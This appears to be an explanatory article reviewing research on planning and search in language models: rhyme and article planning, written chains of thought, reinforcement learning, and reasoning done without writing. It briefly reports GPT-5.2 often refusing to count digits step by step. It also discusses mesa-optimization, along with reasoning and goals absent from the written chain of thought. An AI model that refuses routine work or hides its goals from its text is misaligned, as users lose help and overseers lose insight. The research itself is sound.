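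Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences like this. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". Where the models had failed, multiplying the features by five helped considerably, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because a model can write "a" by default.

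A feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often appear together. To check, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effects were much weaker than when the other features could change, so the plan works partly through intermediate steps. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. But the researchers found similar mechanisms when the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the answer to a subtraction problem, as in "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and number are less likely to form a unit. Smaller models could often work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

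Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested whether steering affected a model's answer only by changing the verb before it. They told Gemma3 27B that there had been seven keys and four were lost, and asked how many were left. Steering towards the answer 1 at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed some representation of the answer, not just the verb. This was one of the best examples, but on average steering changed the number in fewer than one in ten cases.

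Small models may also choose between "a" and "an" by planning the noun that follows. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They found a direction in the models' word vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from other words, even when the spelling is misleading, as in "hour". They then trained a map that takes the activations just before an article and predicts the noun after it. In the late layers, the right noun was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. They used the map to convert the vowel-sound direction into a corresponding direction in the activations before the article. Steering along that direction switched the article in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model.

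Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model already predicted both the article and the noun correctly. They tested how models succeed and didn't measure how often, so their findings don't necessarily contradict the poor results for small Qwen-3 models. Their steering result has a possible weakness. A model about to write "an" will probably follow it with a word that starts with a vowel sound, so the map could have learned to infer the sound from the article. The direction they steered would then partly represent the choice of article itself.

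### Rhymes in open models

The evidence for planning is much more mixed in couplets, where the model has to prepare several words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track the structure of a poem made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

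When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning of a sort. To test for backward planning, they took second lines written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed them. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words in the steered lines had not set up that rhyme any better.

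In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model showed something closer to Haiku's plans. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering similar features while the models continued children's stories sometimes produced whole phrases that led up to the chosen word, such as "had a recurring dream". Hanna and Ameisen think these features may be an early form of a planning mechanism that larger models use more reliably.

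Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged its activations on first lines with each rhyme, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one.

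To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked the model to supply a word without seeing the first line. A line planned around an "-ight" rhyme should still lead to an "-ight" word. All the models did better than chance, and lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The team concluded that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

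Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the prompt a model stores information about the rhyme. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone. In couplets, the rhyming word comes on average about eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the break predicted it far better. The advantage of probing at the line break rather than the next position grew with model size, though in the smaller Qwen and Llama models it was indistinguishable from zero.

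They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other poem's rhyme when they patched all layers at one position:

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Patching one layer there switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. Around layer 30, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break began to work, which suggests that the model moves the information from the word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. When they let only those heads carry the other poem's sound to the line break, the rhyme switched in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of patching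 the whole layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. These patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for patching a single layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, on the carrot line given to Haiku. The paper counts a model as planning only if it has a feature that points to a specific later token. Suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one token leading up to the later one, and remove the later token from the output. Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no group of features passed the test. Features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote the word. Until then, the model seemed to combine features for the right sounds with features for compulsion,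 which "had to grab" had activated.

The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which Python numbers 1. The model wrote a comma after the list's name because it planned to specify that item. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", it closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. Nainani and colleagues found that the model switched between planning and improvising from one problem to the next, and even within the same program.

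### How far method explains the disagreement

Much of the apparent conflict comes from where researchers intervene. Any model that rhymes has to get the sound from the last word of the first line. Steering or patching that word is therefore much like rewriting the prompt, and would change the final rhyme whether or not the model had chosen one in advance.

The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have added any rhyme information found there. The results agree well. Maar and colleagues could steer strongly at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2, found the effect only in Gemma 3 27B. Even Gemma 3 27B does not rely on the line break alone. It still rhymed well when Maar's team blocked attention to just the line break or just the last word, and failed only when they blocked both.

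A model could also store a sound at the line break without having chosen a word. Ma and Rui's patching tested only forward planning. It measured whether the second line ended in the new rhyme, but not whether the model had chosen the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme.

The two tests of backward planning differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and steered strongly towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so only those words could help predict the rhyme. But their test may pick up the poem's topic as well as planning. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness could easily lead to "light". Steering reduces this problem because the first line then belongs to a different rhyme group, though the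 averages used for steering might also carry some of the typical topics.

The model could also pass Maar's test by preparing only the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads account for most of the steering effect in the examples the team analyzed, and they usually matter only towards the end of the line. This fits with the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found, such as "in the night". Both sets of results could come from models that prepare a phrase rather than a whole line.

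The studies also look for different kinds of plans. Most of Maar and colleagues' rhyme tests look for a plan to use any of a group of words with the same sound, while Nainani and colleagues' criteria require a plan for a particular word. A model that represents "-it" throughout the line but chooses "habit" only at the end could pass the first kind of test and fail the second. When Maar's team tried to steer the models towards "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, they changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may appear only in larger models.

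Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B but makes no use of the line break. Differences in method do not explain this, and nobody has worked out what does. Training may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the model always continues from the correct human text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training still supplies "an". In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own writing and has to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

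### Several candidates, but no known score

Haiku comes closer to the 2019 definition than the adding models do. Two possible endings are active at the line break, the model uses one of them, and suppressing that one tends to make it use the other. This is good evidence that the model represents candidate endings, but the evidence that it scores and compares them is much weaker.

The most obvious candidate for a score is the strength of each word's features. In the carrot couplet, "rabbit" fits both the sound and the carrot, so it should get support from both, while "habit" gets it mainly from the sound. If the model chooses the word with the stronger features, the activations would work somewhat like the path strengths in the Sokoban network. But features can also add up support for an answer without any search, as the arithmetic neurons do. To count as a score, the strength of "rabbit"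 would have to reflect how good a line ending in "rabbit" would be, not merely how closely the word is associated with carrots and the sound "-it", and none of these studies measured whether it does.

The choice between candidates might happen outside the network, in the program that picks each token. Both "rabbit" and "habit" could raise the probability of words that lead to them. Once the program picked a word that suits only one of the two lines, such as "like", that word would settle the choice, and later forward passes would continue from there.

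Information inside a model about alternatives it didn't choose is no better evidence that the model compared them. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found that models' internal states preserve information about correct continuations the models did not choose. The paper gives three possible explanations: the model may have computed where the alternatives lead, it may only have encoded facts about the situation that imply them, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them.

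The required sound has some features of an explicit objective. The models represent it, and changing it makes them write for a different rhyme. But it comes from the prompt, like the goal vertex in the path-finding networks. The experiment with "green" also suggests that Haiku uses the sound to propose words but does not check the chosen word against it.

A more direct test would make one candidate word a worse choice without changing how well it fits the sound and the topic. For example, researchers could ask for a second line of exactly three words and find poems in which only one of the two planned words allows a sensible line that short. If the model compares the lines it could write, the other word's features should weaken at the line break, before the second line begins. Strengthening those features again should make the model choose that word, even if the line is worse.

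## Reasoning models that search in written text

A model that picks a rhyme before it writes the line has to hold its candidates in its activations, but a model that reasons in writing can store them in the text. Some researchers think most search in language models happens this way. Each forward pass proposes, checks or abandons a step, and the text records the result for later passes. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka and dxu compare this to the brain, which can also do only a limited amount of computation in a short time. Long-term, goal-directed thought may come from many short computations chained together.

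In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues expected that being able to store intermediate results would favor search, and gave recurrent networks as an example. Those networks store the results as activations, whereas a reasoning model can store them as text.

An informal experiment with two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, shows how much writing out the reasoning can matter. Each entry in a list gave some digits and a position, and the models had to name the entry with the largest digit at its stated position. Both did best when they explained their reasoning first. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo failed, and GPT-4-turbo had some success only if the instructions came before the list, so that it could work out each entry's digit as it read. However, both models may have failed with the instructions at the end because even looking up one digit from memory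 was hard for them.

### A short written search

Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The invented example below shows the kind of text they produce when asked to make 24 from the numbers 2, 7, 8 and 9, using each once.

```
24 is 8 × 3. Can 2, 7 and 9 make 3?
9 − 7 = 2, and 2 + 2 = 4. Too big.
7 × 2 = 14, and 14 − 9 = 5. Too big.
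Wait, maybe subtract the 8 instead.
Then 2, 7 and 9 have to make 32.
7 + 9 = 16, and 16 × 2 = 32.
32 − 8 = 24. That uses all four numbers.
```

The first line proposes a plan, the next two check ways to carry it out, and "Wait" marks the backtrack. No single forward pass has to do much. One pass might produce the idea of 8 × 3 from familiarity with multiplication, and others do small sums with heuristics like those described earlier. The failed attempts stay in the text, so later passes can avoid repeating them. The search is incomplete, because the model drops 8 × 3 after only two attempts. The plan does in fact fail, but two attempts aren't enough to prove it.

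Developers can also put the search in a program around the model. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes programs that keep a list of partial solutions, expand some of them, evaluate the results and discard branches that look unpromising. A reasoning model needs no such program. The code around it only picks each token and appends it to the text, so the trained network produces all the proposals, checks and backtracks.

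### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. Without written steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of simple logic gates can solve these problems without the longest chain of gates growing with the input.

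Some easy-sounding problems probably lie outside this class. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the task is to read a list of rearrangements of the cups and find where the ball ends up. A person can follow the list and remember only the ball's current position. If a standard conjecture is true, a transformer that has to answer immediately can't solve this problem for lists of every length. But if it writes down the ball's position after each rearrangement, every step becomes a simple lookup.

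The results depend on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether one point in a directed graph leads to another |
| About n | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Any power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

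*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) helps explain why this works. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can simulate a circuit with T gates, because each gate value it writes down becomes a new input, which resets that value's depth to zero. The paper also reports an experiment much like the cup problem, in which networks composed rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing.

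A language model can add to its text but can't overwrite it as a computer overwrites its memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of these results, explains how a transformer can still simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The text records every move along the tape and every symbol written. To find the current symbol, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's position, then looks up the last symbol written there. A model searching in text has to do something similar when it backtracks, because it must find an earlier state in what it has already written.

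The limits on what a model can compute in one forward pass depend on unproven assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The theory also concerns inputs of unlimited length, and the path-finding networks could look several steps ahead in a small graph in one forward pass. Written steps don't make every search feasible either. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that the hardest search problems, called NP-hard, would still need more than a polynomial number of steps unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

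Tomlinson and colleagues also proved a minimum number of written tokens for some easier problems. They modeled a transformer that can bring only a fixed amount of information from earlier to later text each time it produces a token. To decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, such a transformer must write a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of edges. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on graphs with up to 101 points. Its accuracy quickly fell to chance with reasoning switched off but was nearly perfect with reasoning on, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

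They could not see that hidden reasoning, so they also switched it off and told the model to "think step by step" in its answer. The model wrote out a graph search without being told which method to use. Limits of 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but 200 words were enough even for the largest graphs. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 depends on written steps for this task. But a model that can write out a procedure won't always use it. When asked to count the ones in a string of digits, GPT-5.2 often refused to go through the digits one by one, or skipped the steps and gave a wrong total.

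### How models came to write searches

At first, researchers got models to write intermediate steps just by prompting them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later methods that added selection. One sampled several chains of thought and took the most common answer. Another, called STaR, trained a model on whichever of its own explanations had led to correct answers.

Other projects trained models directly on records of searches, and *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes several of them. Stream of Search (2024) turned depth-first and breadth-first searches into text, including the dead ends. Searchformer (2024) trained transformers on the steps of the A* algorithm. ASTRO (2025) converted tree searches into reasoning that includes reflection and recovery from mistakes. These models search in writing because people gave them searches to imitate, so they are weak evidence that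 training would produce search without such examples.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers provides better evidence. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1 (2025). According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for the right format. Nothing graded the reasoning itself, but the model began to check and reflect on its own work. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" when this began.

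Training can make backtracking more common without rewarding it directly. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes every token in the two right answers more likely, including any "Wait" that came before a useful correction. If answers that backtrack are right more often, backtracking becomes more common.

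### Did training create the search?

This explanation requires the model to backtrack occasionally before the training starts, which it does. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gandhi and colleagues, who found backtracking and verification in base models, which have only learned to predict text. This is unsurprising, since people also write down their mistakes and corrections. Venhoff and colleagues argue that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such abilities. However, the ProRL project reported that longer reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve.

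Researchers often test these views by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a model's chance of success in one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model's advantage over the base model should shrink as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025.

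Zhang and colleagues found the same result with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 120 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition. They also built a hybrid of the base model and the trained model. Where the two ranked different tokens first, the hybrid used the trained model's choice, and it sampled from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model.

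| Problems solved at least once | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

In the main experiment, the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Its answers were almost twice as long as the base model's, so a few borrowed tokens changed much of the text that followed. In one answer, the base model would have moved on after adding up a total. The borrowed "Wait" led instead to "but we need to ensure that we are not double-counting".

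The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever the word was among its five most likely tokens, its accuracy fell to 6.25%. All 282 answers with six or more forced insertions were wrong. A pause seems to help only when there is something to reconsider, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may improve the model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the successful hybrid answers they examined, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were pauses and similar words.

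These results favor amplification, at least for small models with this amount of training. They don't show that reinforcement learning never creates anything new. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of the base model's successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses. A solution that appears once in thousands of attempts also has little practical use until training makes it common. Whether reinforcement learning amplifies or creates an ability matters to the 2019 hypothesis mainly because it affects which stage of training produced the search. Pretraining on human text may have supplied the components of search, as Hubinger and colleagues' argument about modeling humans suggests, while reinforcement learning made the model use them regularly and in the right places.

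### When a written search beats fresh attempts

After a mistake, a model could continue from its failed attempt or start again without it. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, asked when it is better to keep the failed attempts in the text. The answer depends on how early in an attempt the model can locate its mistake.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, with two options at each, and the model picks the right one half the time. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. If the model identifies the first wrong step after each failure and never repeats it, each failure determines the right choice for at least one step, so the model needs at most 21 attempts. If it can find mistakes only in the second half of an attempt, it keeps trying different endings to the same bad start. Wolf and colleagues proved that in this case its chance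 of taking the right first step doesn't improve for at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts.

Real models don't identify mistakes perfectly or avoid them completely afterwards. The theory therefore assumes only that each criticism makes a step less likely. If ℓ₀ is the step's original score before the softmax and n is the number of times the model has marked it as wrong, its new score is

$$\ell = \ell_0 - \eta n,$$

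where η measures how strongly the model responds to its own criticism. Take a wrong step that is nine times as likely as the right one. With η = 1, three criticisms divide the odds by e³, or about 20, and the right step's probability rises from 10% to 69%. Under these assumptions, the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, as long as the model finds the earliest mistake often enough. Wolf and colleagues also proved that a rule of this form is optimal in a simplified version of reinforcement learning, which may help explain why written search emerges.

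They tested parts of the theory on small models. Qwen-3-4B could often locate the first error in an arithmetic chain, though it sometimes pointed to a later step. They also took a small model trained on R1's outputs, interrupted it about every thousand tokens, and let it finish many times from each point to measure its chance of success. This chance generally rose towards 1 in successful solutions, but stayed low and fluctuated in unsuccessful ones. Most self-corrections changed the chance of success little and some lowered it, but a few raised it greatly.

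This result is useful because it measures how the text affects what the model does next, not just whether the text looks like reflection. The researchers also found that many failures came from loops, in which the model returned to a line it had already rejected. The theory assumes that such loops don't happen.

### Where written searches go wrong

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, converted the reasoning of Qwen3-8B into trees that show when the model derives, assumes or checks something, or closes a branch. For each state, a program worked out whether a correct solution was still possible.

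In one logic puzzle, the model split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it dropped Case 2, even though that case could still have led to the solution. It then worked on Case 1, at one point contradicting the case's own assumption, and rejected the case only at step 112. The shape of the search depended on the task. On logic puzzles, the model wrote long chains with a few splits, while in the Game of 24 it tried many short alternatives from the same starting point. On planning problems, it rarely branched.

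When the model abandoned a good branch, it usually still reached the right answer, but it typically spent about a fifth of its tokens elsewhere before returning. Errors in checking were more serious. The model seldom caught a step that didn't follow from earlier results, and answers containing such a step had 2.9 times the odds of being wrong, compared with answers of the same length on the same task. Larger models may check their work better, but *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that current frontier models devote comparable shares of their written reasoning to planning, exploration and verification. The models organized these steps into differently shaped trees, and a model called Astra produced the most compact ones.

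The growing text can cause mistakes, because the model has to find the relevant state among old attempts. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) points out that Searchformer, which received the whole record at every step, did worse on harder problems. The researchers trained small transformers to read one piece of stored text at a time, write new pieces and name the piece to read next. These models solved over 99% of new problems in two planning puzzles, stacking blocks and sorting pancakes by flipping part of the pile. A version that stored its text as a stack, always reading the top entry, carried out depth-first search in mazes. The researchers had taught the models these procedures step by step, so the results show how well text can serve as memory for a search but don't show that models discover this arrangement themselves.

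### The model, or the model with its text?

Written reasoning meets more of the 2019 account's conditions than anything researchers have found inside a language model's single forward pass. Readers can see the candidates if the text reflects the computation behind the answer, which it doesn't always do. They can also see selection when the model rejects one approach and continues with another. Wolf and colleagues' measurements suggest that some of these corrections affect the outcome.

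The score is less explicit. In the example, the model judges a candidate "Too big" in one or a few forward passes, probably using heuristics. It can spread a difficult check over several written steps, but each step still depends on forward passes. The quality of the search therefore depends heavily on judgments that may not involve search themselves. AlphaGo similarly combined search with learned heuristics, but people wrote its search procedure.

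If this counts as optimization, it isn't obvious what the optimizer is. The 2019 paper applied "mesa-optimizer" to a trained network, and one could object that text outside the network makes the search external. But the paper's example of stored state was a recurrent network, whose saved activations are clearly part of the learned algorithm. Text plays the same role here, although a person can read and edit it. Reinforcement learning also rewards the final answer, which comes after hundreds or thousands of forward passes, so it selects weights for how well the whole process works.

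It therefore makes more sense to apply the term to the model together with the text it writes. The hybrid in Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports this choice, because two sets of weights contributed to the same chain of thought and neither alone carried out the reasoning that led to the answer. Researchers who probe only the activations at one token might find no competing plans, even if the model considers several over the next page.

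The goal is also written explicitly in the text, and if the puzzle's target were changed from 24 to 30, the same methods would be used to reach the new target. But the user supplies that goal, as in the path-finding networks. If the model acquired a goal in training, it might not appear in the chain of thought.

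## What models work out without writing it down

The view that language models do most of their searching in writing combines two claims. One is that hard problems need written steps, because a single forward pass can't do enough work in sequence. The other is that the written steps show what led to the answer. Either could be true without the other. A model might need to write out a long calculation but leave out the hint it used to choose a method. It might also accurately describe reasoning that it could have done without writing it down.

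### Answering at once

Researchers measure how much a model can work out without writing by making it answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions that chain facts together. In one, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. This takes two steps, or "hops", because the model needs to know that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. In a three-hop question, it had to name the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

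GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%, and 60% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Adding the numbers also raised Gemini's score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so he rejected any response that contained reasoning. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's scores.

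Part of the difficulty is recalling the facts rather than chaining them. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

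Each fact in these questions leads to only one next fact, so answering them doesn't require search. But a model's answers show roughly how many dependent steps it can fit into one pass, and that number limits how deep an internal search could go.

Written reasoning makes a larger difference in mathematics. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) tested Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. The model solved 45% when it answered immediately, 51% when the prompt added counting or repeated the problem, and 90.6% with 12,000 tokens of reasoning. One problem it could solve without written reasoning was to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105.

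Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a strong high-school competitor. With the problem repeated, the model solved about half of those rated at three to four minutes. Because the time estimates came from a model, this is a rough measure of what one pass can do. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could still handle much longer mathematics tasks with written reasoning than without it.

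Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on expressions with five to seven arithmetic operations and on four-digit multiplication. Some of their results were:

| Model | Arithmetic, at once | Arithmetic, with counting | Multiplication, at once | Multiplication, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
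| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

In Greenblatt's 2025 tests on similar expressions, GPT-4 scored 10.5%. Models can clearly calculate more without writing anything down than they once could, but the size of the latest increase is uncertain. Baherwani and colleagues could not control how each company ran its model. With GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, they also could not write the start of the model's answer to keep it from writing anything else first. They therefore advise against using the table to rank models.

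### What writing adds to planning

Planning is a closer test of search, because a planner must consider where different actions lead. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on puzzles that require a series of permitted actions to reach a goal. Each question covered one part of planning, such as listing the actions possible now or naming one that can never become possible.

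On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% when it answered at once and 62.0% with written reasoning. As an agent, it recorded its search in files, including one for states still to explore and another for dead ends. It scored only 53.6% this way, although the researchers had designed the files to support branching and backtracking.

The pattern of right and wrong answers suggested two separate abilities. Huang and colleagues call one "operational reasoning", which means working out which actions are allowed and what they change. The other, "structural enumeration", means working out what could happen anywhere in the puzzle. In their best-fitting model, the chance of a correct answer is

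$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2),$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts each difference into a probability. If the operational part succeeds 90% of the time and the structural part 10%, the answer is right 9% of the time. Perfect operational reasoning would raise this only to 10%.

Larger models and written reasoning improved the operational ability but hardly changed the structural one. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B found the first faulty step in a plan 93.1% of the time, but correctly answered only 6.9% of questions about actions that can never become possible.

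The researchers then gave the model a verified list of everything it could reach. On questions about which facts could become true, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model instead had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because it mistranslated the puzzle into code. The model could use the results of an exploration that it couldn't reliably carry out. But the complete list raised accuracy on impossible actions only to 10.0%, so the missing list can't be the whole problem.

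These results are a reason to doubt that written reasoning makes a model a reliable searcher. They are consistent with GPT-5.2's nearly perfect written graph searches, which covered at most 101 points. One of the planning puzzles had more than 200,000 states at a depth of eight moves, far too many to write out. Huang and colleagues also didn't test the largest commercial models.

The models' activations contained some information that their answers didn't reflect. When asked whether a proposed answer was valid, the models were right 50% of the time on average, but probes trained on their activations were right 66% of the time.

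### Computation over meaningless tokens

The counting in Greenblatt's prompts consists of filler tokens, which contain no information about the problem. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with periods and found no benefit. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only if their training includes written solutions whose parts the network can compute in parallel.

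Filler tokens, such as dots, let a model do more computation but not more steps in sequence. In a model with 60 layers, ten dots allow 600 extra layer computations. But information from a dot can reach later positions only at higher layers, so the longest chain of dependent steps is still 60 layers. Written steps avoid this limit by feeding results back in at the first layer. A dot can't carry results back this way because it is the same whatever the model has computed.

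A model could still search in parallel. In the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers, it could test a different combination at each dot and then, at the answer position, select one that works, all without writing out the candidates.

Large models now benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt found the effect in models as far back as Claude 3 Opus. With filler or repetition, the models that benefit most can solve mathematics problems that take people about 1.3 times as long as the ones they can solve without it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which examined what happens inside the model, found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on chains of equations from 31% to 61%.

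They also asked for sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, which are 74 and 6. They could use the logit lens to read the first number mostly from the early filler positions and the second from later ones. The sum, 80 in this case, appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

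To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied the stored activations at the dots from one question to the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might produce, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The activations at the dots therefore influence the answer, although the model can still read the original question directly.

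On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without filler, but across more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to spread an ordinary forward pass over more positions rather than provide a silent chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues based this comparison on a visual pattern in one task, however. The values they decoded were steps in a single calculation, not competing answers.

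Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B with filler. After training, the model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts but hardly more likely to solve it in one. They speculate that the model searches during the filler by exploring several candidate answers. They have no direct evidence of this, and acknowledge that more varied answers would produce the same pattern. One test they propose is to sample many answers from the same stored filler activations.

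Some gains from filler have little to do with extra reasoning. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped even when they prevented it from attending to the question. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models tending to benefit more. Greenblatt found the opposite in mathematics, where weak models gained little. The multiple-choice gains may come partly from a change in how the models respond to the prompt.

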